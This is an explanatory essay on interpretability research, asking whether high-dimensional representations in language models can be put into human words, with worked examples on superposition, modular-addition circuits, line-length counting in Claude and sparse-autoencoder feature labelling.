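# High-dimensional representations in neural networks and the limits of human articulation

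## What does it mean to say that a model holds more than people can say?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Such networks translate languages, predict the structure of proteins and hold conversations, and they store what they have learned as very long lists of numbers. The strongest conclusion some philosophers and AI researchers draw from this is that a trained network may contain an organisation of reality that no human could ever fully state or picture.

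The information scholar Jenna Burrell gave an early version of this idea in 2016, when she separated three reasons people cannot see how machine-learning systems reach their decisions. Companies and governments keep some algorithms secret, most people cannot read code, and the technique itself creates a mismatch between "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and human-scale reasoning. Training adjusts a very large number of quantities together until the errors shrink, and nothing in that procedure requires the result to make sense in the terms people reason with. Fazi (2021), in *Beyond Human*, builds on Burrell's distinction and goes further, arguing that deep learning abstracts in ways that humans currently have no adequate cognitive representation for.

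AI researchers have made similar claims more recently. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that humans and machines conceptualise the world differently. The computer scientist Jeff Clune told Quanta Magazine, "You can't reduce a trillion-parameter system to simple explanations" (*Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, 2026). Cheng (2026) makes the boldest claim, in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, that a language model's most valuable abilities are exactly the ones that no set of human-readable rules can capture. The paper is a single-author preprint that offers an argument and no experiment.

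These people do not all mean the same thing. Clune rules out simple explanations but not complicated ones. Hewitt and his co-authors think people lack the right words and should coin some. Cheng thinks putting everything into words is impossible in principle. Telling these claims apart first requires knowing what the numbers are.

### From a word to a list of numbers

A language model is a network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then go through a series of layers, each of which multiplies and adds the numbers it receives and passes new numbers on. The quantities that determine this arithmetic are called parameters. Training sets them by repeatedly comparing the network's predictions with real text and shifting each parameter slightly in the direction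 that reduces the error.

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one piece of input. Activation vectors change with every input, unlike parameters, which stay fixed after training. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes how the vector at one position in a text changes across layers. At the first layer, it encodes little more than the token at that position. Later layers add information to it, and at the end one multiplication turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores determine the model's prediction.

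Take the word "dog", and suppose that a layer produces only three numbers for it: (3, 4, 0). Each entry is one dimension. Treating the three entries as axes of a space makes "dog" an arrow pointing somewhere in that space. Let "pet" be (4, 3, 0) and "molasses" (3, 0, 4). A common way to compare two arrows is to measure how nearly they point the same way:

similarity = (sum of the products of matching entries) ÷ (length of one arrow × length of the other)

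All three arrows here have length 5. For "dog" and "pet" the similarity is (12 + 12 + 0) ÷ 25, or 0.96, and for "dog" and "molasses" it is (9 + 0 + 0) ÷ 25, or 0.36. A value of 1 means that the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. These numbers are invented, but Quanta Magazine explains that in an actual language model the vector for "dog" is relatively close to those for "pet", "bark" and "furry" and farther from the one for "molasses".

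A feature is a direction or shape in this space that corresponds to one property the network represents. It need not line up with any single dimension. Suppose tameness in the toy layer increases along the diagonal between the first two axes. Then "dog" and "pet" each have a value of about 4.9 along the diagonal, and "molasses" has only about 2.1. The first entry alone would not show this difference, because it is 3 for both "dog" and "molasses".

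A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the network uses. Showing that a state carries information requires different evidence from showing that the network uses it. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) describes evidence of the first kind, from a study of several openly available models, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. The study found that sufficiently large models develop distinct vectors for different degrees of plausibility. These vectors distinguished even categories as close as improbable and impossible events with roughly 85% accuracy.

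Accuracy of that sort shows that a network holds the information, but to show that the network uses it, researchers have to change the internal state and watch the output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports such a test on Claude, the company's language model. The prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Partway through the computation, a pattern linked to "spider" became active, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

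A model's "worldview" can then mean the whole pattern of similarities and inferences that it has learned. To measure the similarities, researchers feed a list of words such as dog, cat, wolf and jellyfish into two models, record the vectors, and compare the overall shapes of the two clusters. Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University described this to Quanta as measuring "the similarity of similarities". The vector for jellyfish might be far from the one for dog in both models, while dog is closer to cat in one model and closer to wolf in the other. Experiments can also reveal the inferences. When Anthropic researchers swapped the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match. This use of "worldview" doesn't assume that a model believes anything, since a railway map also encodes which stations are close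 together and which routes connect them.

The limit on what a model can report about itself is separate from the limit on what people can put into words. Anthropic also found that the patterns Claude can readily report on hold only a few dozen concepts at a time and account for less than a tenth of its internal activity. These figures don't measure the human limit, because a researcher with the right instruments may be able to name a state that the model cannot report.

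### Five readings of the claim

Someone who says that a model holds more than people can say may mean that nobody can picture what it holds, that no existing word describes it, that stating it would take too long, that people could write it down but nobody would understand it, or that it is beyond human thought and language altogether.

The claim that people cannot picture these spaces is the least controversial. Layers in modern models have many thousands of neurons, each entry in a vector records the activity of one neuron, and nobody can visualise an arrow in a space with thousands of axes. But this leaves open whether people can describe what is in the space. A weather station that logs temperature, pressure, humidity and wind speed records a point in four dimensions, and anyone can read the log even though no one can draw four axes at right angles to one another. The similarity formula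 above works for ten thousand entries just as it does for three. The vectors in the study that Brown University describes have far too many entries to draw, but "improbable" and "impossible" are ordinary English words.

Missing words are a separate problem, and people have it outside AI too. In *Language models and the ineffable*, Trott points out that it is hard to describe a face without saying whose it resembles. He also reports research showing that English speakers agree less on words for odours than on words for things they see, while the Jahai, a hunter-gatherer community, name odours as consistently as sights. English speakers' trouble with smells therefore comes at least partly from English. Hewitt and colleagues give the examples of the Dutch "gezelligheid", a warm and sociable cosiness, and the Korean "jeong", an affection that grows only with time. Their example from AI is move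 37, which AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised strong players, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest that it may have reflected a general concept that humans had not yet formed, though nobody has isolated such a concept.

A model's vocabulary can also differ from ours when the meaning is easy to state. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) reports an informal experiment in which researchers added a new word to the Gemma language model and trained it to call up single-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word, one of its suggestions was "lack", which struck the researchers as having little to do with the meaning. They call a word like this a "machine-only synonym" because it has a causal effect on the model but makes no intuitive sense to people.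 Yet people can describe what the new word was trained to produce in plain English, as "a one-sentence answer". Hewitt and his co-authors grant that it may be possible to describe any concept that lacks its own word in existing language, though the description may be long and cumbersome.

Some facts are too long for anyone to say or think as a whole. An extreme example, from the philosopher Thomas Hofweber's *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, is the exact distance between every pair of sand grains on Earth. He estimates that there are about 10²⁴ grains, which gives some 5 × 10⁴⁷ pairs. A person who could recite a billion distances a second would need more than 10³¹ years to finish. But a person can state the distance between any two grains, and the complete fact is just a great many such statements joined by "and". Hofweber calls such a fact de facto ineffable, meaning that only a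 lack of time or memory keeps people from saying or thinking it.

Reading out the parameters of a network with a trillion of them, at one per second, would take about 32,000 years. But each parameter is a number that anyone could say, so the length of the list alone gives no reason to think that any part of the network can't be put into words.

Researchers already have something close to the whole list, because a computer can store what a person could never recite. Hewitt and colleagues observe that researchers have access to a network's exact forward pass, the full sequence of calculations from input to output, and that this is as precise a program of its behaviour as anyone could hope for. Yet nobody counts having it as understanding the network. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose nervous system neuroscientists have mapped connection by connection without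 gaining a meaningful understanding of the worm. The obstacle here is comprehension, and Burrell's mismatch with human-scale reasoning is an obstacle of the same kind. Shortening the text would not necessarily remove it, since even a single page of symbols can be impossible to understand.

Whether a model can be understood depends partly on who is trying to understand it. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) describes a small network that researchers trained on modular arithmetic, in which counting starts again after a fixed number, as on a clock face. A complete written record of the network existed as soon as training ended, but nobody could tell from it what the network had learned until researchers worked out how to read it. Even then, only people who knew the necessary mathematics could follow the explanation. Past failures to understand a network are therefore weak evidence that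 no human could understand it. That stronger claim is about the limits of human minds and needs separate support.

Hofweber distinguishes ineffability from both incomprehensibility and ignorance. It may be incomprehensible why there is anything at all, he notes, but it is easy to say that there is something. Similarly, nobody can find out whether the number of grains of sand on Earth was odd or even on 18 February 1923, but both possibilities are easy to state.

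On the strongest reading, a model holds facts that are completely ineffable, which in Hofweber's terms means that people could neither say nor think them even with unlimited time and memory. To keep the idea from becoming trivial, he requires that the limit apply to thought as well as speech, so a mystic who grasps an insight but cannot communicate it is not an example. It must also be a limit for human beings, regardless of what other creatures could think or other languages could express. Finally, it must concern conceptual representation, the kind found in thoughts and sentences. A camera could photograph an ineffable event without anyone being able to state what was happening. Similarly, saving an activation vector to disk is not the same as saying what it represents.

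No one can give an example of a completely ineffable fact, because stating the fact would show that it was not ineffable. The idea involves no contradiction, because people can still say true things about such a fact, for instance that they cannot state it. Hofweber finds arguments both for and against the existence of such facts.

Cheng's essay shows how easily a writer can shift from one reading to another. It discusses Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese parable. Each of his cuts depends on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones and many other things at once. Cheng first describes a de facto limit, saying that a thick enough manual could in theory describe the skill but would be impossible to write in practice. Shortly afterwards, Cheng denies that the difficulty is one of quantity. Cheng argues that the skill is continuous and language is discrete, so words can only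 approximate it, as ever smaller mosaic tiles approximate an oil painting without becoming one. If that is right, no amount of time or paper would be enough to describe the skill fully.

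## How many dimensions do models use, and does it matter that nobody can picture them?

Whether language models work in millions or billions of dimensions, as people sometimes say, depends on what one counts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the figures for a 2026 language model whose parameters anyone can download. Each of the model's 93 layers passes on a vector of 7,168 numbers for each token, so one token produces 93 × 7,168, or 666,624, numbers. A text of 10,000 tokens, roughly a long magazine article, produces about 6.67 billion. The longest text the model accepts is just over a million tokens, which would produce about 700 billion.

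The count is larger still if it includes the numbers computed inside each layer. In 92 of the 93 layers, the model selects 16 of 896 small sub-networks, called experts, to process each token. Each selected expert computes 3,072 intermediate numbers, and together they add about 4.5 million per token.

Parameters are a separate count. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them and uses 104 billion for any one token. One could treat the whole set as a single point in a space of 2.8 trillion dimensions, and training moves that point. But "dog" lies close to "pet" in the space of activation vectors at one layer, which has 7,168 dimensions in Kimi K3. So "billions of dimensions" can describe a model's parameters or the full record of it reading a long text, but it overstates the number of dimensions in any one representation by a factor of about a million.

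The larger totals also overstate how much can vary. When the input is plain text, the fixed parameters and the choice of 10,000 tokens from a vocabulary of about 160,000 determine all 6.67 billion numbers in the activation vectors. Recording each choice takes about 17.3 bits, so the whole text fits in about 22 kilobytes.

### Fitting in more directions than dimensions

A space with 7,168 dimensions can hold at most 7,168 directions that are all at right angles to one another. If every feature needed its own such direction, one layer could represent at most 7,168 features. It could represent far more if the directions could be slightly off right angles.

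We can make an arrow by tossing a coin for each of its d entries and writing +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Every such arrow has length √d, so the similarity of two of them is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by d. Each product is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so most of them cancel, and the typical similarity is about 1/√d. That is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and about 0.012 in 7,168 dimensions.

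Now choose the largest overlap to allow, and call it ε. A standard result about coin tosses, Hoeffding's inequality, puts the chance that two of these arrows overlap by ε or more, in either direction, at no more than 2 exp(−ε²d/2), where exp(x) means the number 2.718… raised to the power x. A set of N arrows contains fewer than N²/2 pairs. The expected number of pairs that overlap too much is therefore below

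N²/2 × 2 exp(−ε²d/2) = N² exp(−ε²d/2)

This is less than 1 as long as N is no larger than exp(ε²d/4). If the expected number of bad pairs is less than 1, some run of tosses must produce none, so at least exp(ε²d/4) nearly perpendicular directions fit into the space. The estimate below uses an ε of 0.1, which allows angles down to about 84 degrees.

| Dimensions | Exactly perpendicular directions | Random directions with overlaps below 0.1 |
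|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | about 1 |
| 7,168 (Kimi K3) | 7,168 | about 60 million |
| 8,192 | 8,192 | about 800 million |

The first row shows that the estimate is cautious, since 100 dimensions can hold 100 perpendicular directions if they are chosen carefully rather than at random. The estimate also grows quickly. Going from 7,168 dimensions to 8,192 multiplies it by 13, and doubling the number of dimensions squares it.

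Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that overlap slightly. For example, three arrows of length 1, drawn on a sheet of paper from the same point and 120 degrees apart, can represent three features in two dimensions. Any two of these arrows have a similarity of −0.5. Adding the arrows for a set of features stores that set. Multiplying the sum entry by entry with one feature's arrow, then adding up the products, gives the reading for that feature. If only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a rule that ignores negative readings recovers the right answer. If the first two are present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the rule still works. If all three are present, the arrows cancel, and the result is the same as if no features were present.

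Superposition depends on most features being absent most of the time. Suppose 50 features with random directions are present in a space of 7,168 dimensions, each at strength 1. Their small overlaps add up to a typical error of about 0.08 when one reads off any other feature, which is easy to tell apart from a signal of 1. If 7,000 features were present at once, the typical error would be about 1, as large as the signal.

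A single entry in an activation vector usually means little because, under superposition, it may contribute to many features at once. Researchers try to separate the features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Superposition makes features hard to find, but that is no reason to expect them to be hard to describe once found.

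### How much of the space the data fills

Activation vectors can occupy a small part of their space, even when that space has room for millions of directions. The intrinsic dimension of a cloud of points is how many numbers are needed to locate a point within it. A telephone cord coils through three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because one number, the distance along the cord, is enough to locate any point on it.

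Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a curve of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's older language models. They gave the model text with lines of a fixed width, recorded its activation vectors, and averaged the vectors for each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and a reconstruction using only six directions captured 95% of their variance. The curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the character count alone determines where a point lies on it, but it bends through six dimensions. For the number of characters left before the end of the line, two dimensions captured 92% of the variance.

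Other quantities have similar shapes. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work by Modell and others, who found that colours ordered by hue, dates of the year and years of the twentieth century each lie along a curve that resembles the seam of a baseball when drawn in three dimensions. The magazine Foom lists loops, helixes, cylinders, trees and fractals among the shapes researchers have seen since at least 2021.

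Each of these measurements tracks one property and averages out everything else that differs between tokens. A single vector may encode the position in the line, the grammar, the topic and the likely next word at once, and each of these adds dimensions. The full set of activation vectors could therefore have a far higher intrinsic dimension than any one curve in it. But if researchers can separate the properties, they don't have to grasp all the dimensions together. Someone studying how the model counts characters, for example, can work with six numbers and ignore the rest.

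### Can people learn to see in four dimensions?

Nobody can picture six dimensions, and it is not clear that people can learn to picture even four. *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans* (Aflalo and Graziano, 2008) reported on five adults who practised finding their way through a four-dimensional computer maze. They played at home, usually for between 15 minutes and an hour a day over several weeks. Each maze was a corridor with three right-angled bends. One bend went left or right, one up or down, and one along the extra dimension, whose two directions the researchers called "hot" and "cold". Shades of red and blue on the screen helped players keep track of this dimension. At the end of the corridor, players turned to aim a pair of crosshairs at the hidden starting point, and the program showed their error in degrees. Pointing at random would give an average error of 90 degrees.

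The players learned to point back accurately. *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces* (Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh, 2020), a review of this research, reports that the players improved quickly over about the first 20 trials, levelled off, and improved again after about 160. They also beat two simulated players that used only three-dimensional reasoning. Aflalo and Graziano suggested that the brain may navigate using general rules for spatial information, which people can apply to new kinds of space with practice, rather than a built-in map of the three-dimensional world.

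A player can also find the way back with arithmetic. If the corridor runs 4 cubes forward, 3 to the right, 5 up and 3 towards "hot", it ends at (4, 3, 5, 3), and the way back is (−4, −3, −5, −3). A player who forgot the fourth dimension and pointed along (−4, −3, −5, 0) would be off by only 23 degrees. A small error is therefore weak evidence of four-dimensional vision, and the comparison with the simulated players matters more. Even that comparison may not settle the question. Ogmen and colleagues note that a later researcher, Wang, objected that players could solve the task with three-dimensional information alone, or by algebra.

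Other experiments have tried to rule out such shortcuts. In one that Ogmen and colleagues describe, four adults watched successive slices of a four-dimensional tetrahedron, as if walking through it along the fourth dimension. They then judged the distance between two corners or the tilt of a surface, without feedback. Their answers followed the true values, but the fraction of variance explained ranged from 0.29 to 0.81 across people and conditions. Wang objected that distance and tilt are one- and two-dimensional properties, and asked three adults to judge hypervolume, the four-dimensional counterpart of volume. Their judgments also followed the true values, though other researchers have questioned whether estimating hypervolume requires a four-dimensional representation either.

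In one study, twelve participants, mostly aged around 20, explored a four-dimensional cube for up to three hours before being tested. Eight could then move between checkpoints with at least 70 per cent success. In a second test, participants saw several views of a cube with differently coloured sides and had to say which colour lay opposite another. Seven did well. The experiments can show that some people learn to act correctly in four dimensions, but the groups were too small to show how common the ability is.

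Being able to act correctly in a space is different from being able to see it. Ogmen and colleagues compare these experiments with older ones in which people wore glasses that turned the world upside down. The wearers adapted well enough to ride a bicycle through city streets, but the world generally still looked upside down to them.

### What gets lost in a plot

Researchers have to reduce activation vectors to two or three dimensions before they can plot them. A common method keeps only the directions along which the vectors vary most. The plot can show that the vectors form a loop or split into groups, but it omits any differences in the other directions. In the toy example, "dog" was (3, 4, 0). A plot of the first two entries would show a word at (3, 4, 50) in the same place as "dog", although the two are 50 units apart.

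Choosing better directions helps, but no flat plot can preserve every distance. At most three points on a sheet of paper can all be the same distance from one another, while 7,168 dimensions allow 7,169 such points. So if a model represents ten concepts as all equally unlike each other, a flat plot has to put some of them closer together than others. A reader who then explains why two nearby concepts belong together is explaining a similarity that the plot created.

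Shapes in a plot can mislead as well. Gurnee and colleagues started with points around a circle, arranged so that each was similar to its neighbours and at right angles to points farther away. This is easy in 150 dimensions. When they squeezed the points into five dimensions and drew three of them, the circle came out wavy. The waves come from packing many points into so few dimensions, so they would appear whatever the points represented.

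Researchers can avoid these errors by calculating similarities in the full space instead of reading them off a plot.

### Adding numbers by turning circles

A small network can learn modular arithmetic using vectors with too many dimensions for anyone to picture. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one to add numbers from 0 to 112, starting again from 0 at 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. Its activation vectors had 128 entries at the start, and a later stage used 512 neurons. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and at first it only memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it also began to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly, so it must have learned something more general than a list of answers.

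The network learned a method that resembles adding hours on a clock. To add 9 and 5 on a twelve-hour clock, the hand turns 270 degrees from the top and then another 150. The total is 420 degrees, or one full turn plus 60 degrees, so the hand points to 2. The network does this on five circles at once. Adding 1 turns the hand by 14/113 of a full turn on the first circle, and by 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the other four.

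The first stage of the network turns each of the two input numbers into hand positions on five circles. Each hand position requires two numbers, how far the hand points sideways and how far it points up, which are the sine and cosine of its angle. Five circles therefore take up ten dimensions.

The middle of the network adds the two turns on each circle. If the first input has turned a hand by angle x and the second by angle y, the network has to find the position for x + y, and two identities from school trigonometry give it:

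cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The last stage tests every possible answer from 0 to 112 by turning the hands back by that amount. The right answer brings every hand back to the top, where the cosine is 1. The network adds up the cosines from all the circles to score each answer.

The model needs more than one circle because a single circle gives some answers almost the same score. When 37 is correct, the answer 45 is 8 steps too far. On the first circle, 8 steps make 112/113 of a full turn, so the hand ends almost at the top, with a cosine of 0.998. On the second circle, the same 8 steps put the hand almost at the bottom, with a cosine of −0.99. If all five circles counted equally, 37 would score 5 and 45 would score about 1.4.

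Nanda and colleagues tested this account by predicting the network's scores for all possible answers from the five circles alone, which explained 95 per cent of the variance. For each of 433 of the 512 neurons, a single circle explained more than 85 per cent of the variation. They also changed the network and measured its loss, the error score that training reduces. Removing any one of the five circles from the output greatly increased the loss. Removing everything except the five circles cut the loss by 70 per cent, which suggests that the leftover activity was mostly noise. Keeping only ten of the 512 directions in the neuron layer halved the loss. When they removed those ten, leaving the other 502, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

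These interventions are much stronger evidence than a good-looking plot, because they show that the network uses the circles. Readers can follow the explanation without picturing ten dimensions at once, because each circle can be drawn on paper and the rest of the explanation is addition.

How far the result applies to other networks is less certain. Nanda and colleagues say that the analysis took a great deal of manual work, and that larger models solve much harder tasks with more mechanisms. Networks differ even on modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier researchers found that changing the training settings could lead a network to learn a different mechanism. Some simpler networks use about half as many frequencies, or step sizes, as there are numbers, which here would be 56 instead of five. Knowing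 the method also doesn't explain how training produces it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) still treats the reliable appearance of these circles from random starting values as something to explain.

### Counting characters along a curve

The curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a test of the same approach in a language model that people used for ordinary work. When a document has lines of a fixed width, the model has to predict where each line will break. A person can see the right-hand edge, but the model receives only tokens, which aren't labeled with their length in characters. In one prompt that Gurnee and colleagues used, the lines were at most 50 characters wide and the current line had reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", was too long to fit, so the correct prediction was a line break. In a matching prompt, the next word was "tin", which fit.

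The model first combines the lengths of the tokens in the current line into a character count. Several attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, each contribute part of this estimate. Their combined outputs place the current token at a point on the curve. The model also stores the width of earlier lines on a similar curve.

Other attention heads compare the two curves to detect when the line is nearly full. Before this step, the vectors for a character count and a line width have a similarity of about 0.25 at most. These heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that the vector for a count aligns almost perfectly with the vector for a slightly larger width. A similarity close to 1 then means that the end of the line is near. Because the rotation works along the whole curve, the same heads can handle lines of many widths.

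One such head gives only a rough answer. The first one that Gurnee and colleagues studied produced similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Other heads use different amounts of rotation and are most precise over different ranges, so adding their outputs separates all the values. Near the end of the network, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie along roughly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it does not. When Gurnee and colleagues applied such a boundary to real text, it ranked a place that needed a line break above one that did not about 91 per cent of the time.

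The model uses six dimensions for a single number because one would be too few. If all 150 counts lay along a straight line, either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart or the vectors for high counts would have to be enormously long. The model also could not compare count and width by rotating one against the other. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would solve both problems, but it would take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six keeps neighbouring counts distinct with far fewer dimensions.

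As with the addition network, the researchers checked that the model relies on this structure. They replaced the part of the activation vector that encoded the true count with the average for a different count, and the model's prediction of where the line should end changed. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to produce this effect. Removing them had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

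The account also helped Gurnee and colleagues fool the model. They noticed that some of the counting heads also respond to the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of changes to computer code. When they inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, those heads attended to the new characters, and the model no longer predicted the line break reliably. They tried 180 two-character insertions. Most reduced the probability of a line break only moderately, and the few that reduced it sharply were mostly related to code.

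Gurnee and colleagues do not know how the model determines the line width when earlier lines have different lengths. It might use the longest line so far or some kind of average. They also found no comparable geometry for the steps that involve the meaning of the text, such as choosing the word "aluminum", and relied on lists of features for those.

A straight-line formula that predicts the character count from the model's early activation vectors explains 98.5% of the variance, so someone could conclude that the model stores the count along a line and miss the bends that make the comparison possible. The researchers began with straight-line formulas and made little progress, partly because they did not yet know that the model represents line width and character count separately. They got further after a method related to the sparse autoencoder gave them separate features to examine, ten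 of which turned out to mark overlapping stretches of the curve. Dozens of features still seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the researchers could tell them apart only by testing them on text whose line lengths they controlled.

That test was possible because people already know what a character count is and can sort text by it. Gurnee and colleagues expect the method to be difficult for concepts nobody knows how to arrange along a scale.

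## When a model is broken into features, how many can be named?

The researchers who studied line breaks knew in advance that they were looking for a character count. A sparse autoencoder lets researchers begin without a list of concepts. It learns a dictionary of features from activation vectors alone, and people or other models then try to work out what each feature means. The share of features that get a good name depends heavily on how researchers build the dictionary and test the names, so it is an imperfect measure of how much of a model people can put into words.

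### How a sparse autoencoder works

The dictionary is a list of arrows in activation space, one for each feature, and it usually holds many more arrows than the space has dimensions. An encoder takes in an activation vector and gives every feature a strength, which is zero for nearly all of them. A decoder multiplies each arrow by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the vector. In the standard version, described in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to make this quantity as small as possible:

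loss = (length of the reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

The reconstruction error is the original vector minus the rebuilt one. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which researchers weight by choosing the number λ. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild every vector from thousands of features at once, and no single feature would mean much. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths, such as 32.

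The three arrows that illustrated superposition, 120 degrees apart, can serve as a toy dictionary, standing for "red", "round" and "heavy". If the vector to rebuild is the "red" arrow, an encoder that ignores negative readings gives strengths of 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds the vector exactly.

For something red and round, the same encoder gives strengths of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The rebuilt vector then points in the right direction but is half the correct length. Strengths of 1, 1 and 0 would rebuild the original vector exactly, but an encoder that doubled every strength would get the first case wrong. The encoder can therefore cause reconstruction error even when the dictionary is perfect.

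### From a feature to a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used one language model to label the features of another. They ran 10 million tokens of text through the model being studied and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they showed the labelling model 40 short passages with the active tokens marked and asked what the passages had in common. One feature was active on phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and its label described words for movement or change that often involve a return or reversal. Labelling a million features would cost about $200, and the labels scored about as well as human-written ones.

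A feature's label depends on which passages the labelling model is shown. Passages where the feature is most active tend to produce a precise label that misses weaker cases, while a sample from the whole range of activity can produce one that is too broad. The procedure in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also includes ten passages where the feature is inactive, which helps the model rule out labels that would fit those passages too.

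To score a label, researchers give a language model the label and new passages, then ask it to predict the feature's activity. In simulation, the oldest method, the model predicts how active the feature is on each token, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the true values. In detection, the model predicts only whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. With equal numbers of active and inactive passages, guessing would be right half the time. In fuzzing, researchers mark tokens in a passage, and the model judges whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature. When Paulo and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings of 81 labels, fuzzing had the highest correlation, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59.

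A feature can have a label that describes it poorly. For one sample sentence, a label about feminine pronouns and nouns that indicate a woman scored 0.95 on detection. Another feature active on the same sentence had a label covering nouns for "people, places, ideas, or concepts", which fits most nouns and scored 0.68.

### What share of features makes sense

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) removed labels from the test. A person sees five passages, four of which activate the same feature, and has to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The researchers took the test themselves on 56 features from a small language model and averaged 65 per cent. They scored above 80 per cent on a third of the features and below 30 per cent on one in seven.

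Paulo and Belrose count a feature as interpretable if a person grasps its meaning intuitively, and they question whether that meaning must fit into a few words. In their test, someone may pick out the passage that doesn't belong without being able to explain the choice. The test therefore measures whether people can recognise a pattern, which is easier than stating it.

The results are lower for some scientific models. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the same kind of test to a model that predicts protein structure. Of 141 features, 61 beat chance by a margin that about seven would reach by luck. The paper uses a stricter standard, so its own count can be no higher. In a model trained on neutrino data, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) found that most of the 1,024 features matched none of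 the concepts tested. Only a few passed checks designed to rule out chance associations.

These figures can't be combined into one success rate because the protein study sampled features from the middle and lower parts of the frequency range, and the neutrino study could only find concepts that someone had thought to test.

A more demanding test is whether the labels can replace the features. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) replaced part of a language model with a wider network in which few neurons are active at once, and labelled those neurons automatically. A second language model then predicted each neuron's activity from its label and the surrounding text, and they fed these predictions back into the first model. The first model's loss rose about as much as if they had replaced that part's output with zeros. They got similar results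 when they used a sparse autoencoder instead.

Part of the difficulty may be that features are rarely active. According to Paulo and colleagues, a given feature is active in less than 0.01 per cent of passages. Suppose a label correctly predicts 90 per cent of the passages where the feature is active and 90 per cent of those where it is inactive. In 10,000 passages, the feature would be active in about one at most, but the label would wrongly predict activity in about 1,000. A label can therefore score 0.9 on a test with equal numbers of active and inactive examples and still be far too vague to replace the feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the explanations need more detail, which leaves open whether longer ones would be enough.

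Some features get poor labels because researchers describe what activates them instead of what they do. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words associated with reputation, but no simple description covers the text that activates it, and its label scored only 0.6 on detection. Among the features they tested, those with low fuzzing scores were on average slightly easier to explain by their effects on the output.

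The surrounding words can also complicate a feature's label. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compared prompts containing a noun with the same prompts with an adjective added, and some features stopped activating when the adjective was present. These features had a weak tendency to get the lowest label scores.

### What the dictionary leaves out

Even perfect labels would cover only what the dictionary captures. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the reconstruction errors of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 language models, using about 247,000 activation vectors. It tested how much of each error a linear formula could predict from the original vector. If the dictionary lacks a feature, the error should contain that feature's direction, and a linear formula should recover much of it. The formula explained between 15 and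 72 per cent of the variance in the errors, depending on the autoencoder.

In the middle layers they examined, the predictable part of the error shrank as the dictionary grew. The rest, which they call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant, provided that the number of active features stayed the same. In some other layers, the nonlinear error also fell a little. If the middle-layer pattern continues, enlarging the dictionary will eventually stop helping.

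Engels and colleagues then trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one trained on the nonlinear part did slightly worse. It left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, against 54 per cent for the linear part, and labels for its features scored about five percentage points lower. But both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

Nobody knows what the nonlinear error consists of. Earlier researchers suggested that some of the remainder might resemble random noise, in which case there would be nothing to name. Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear error is not simply a sum of features the dictionary has yet to learn. A better encoder reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but barely changed the nonlinear part.

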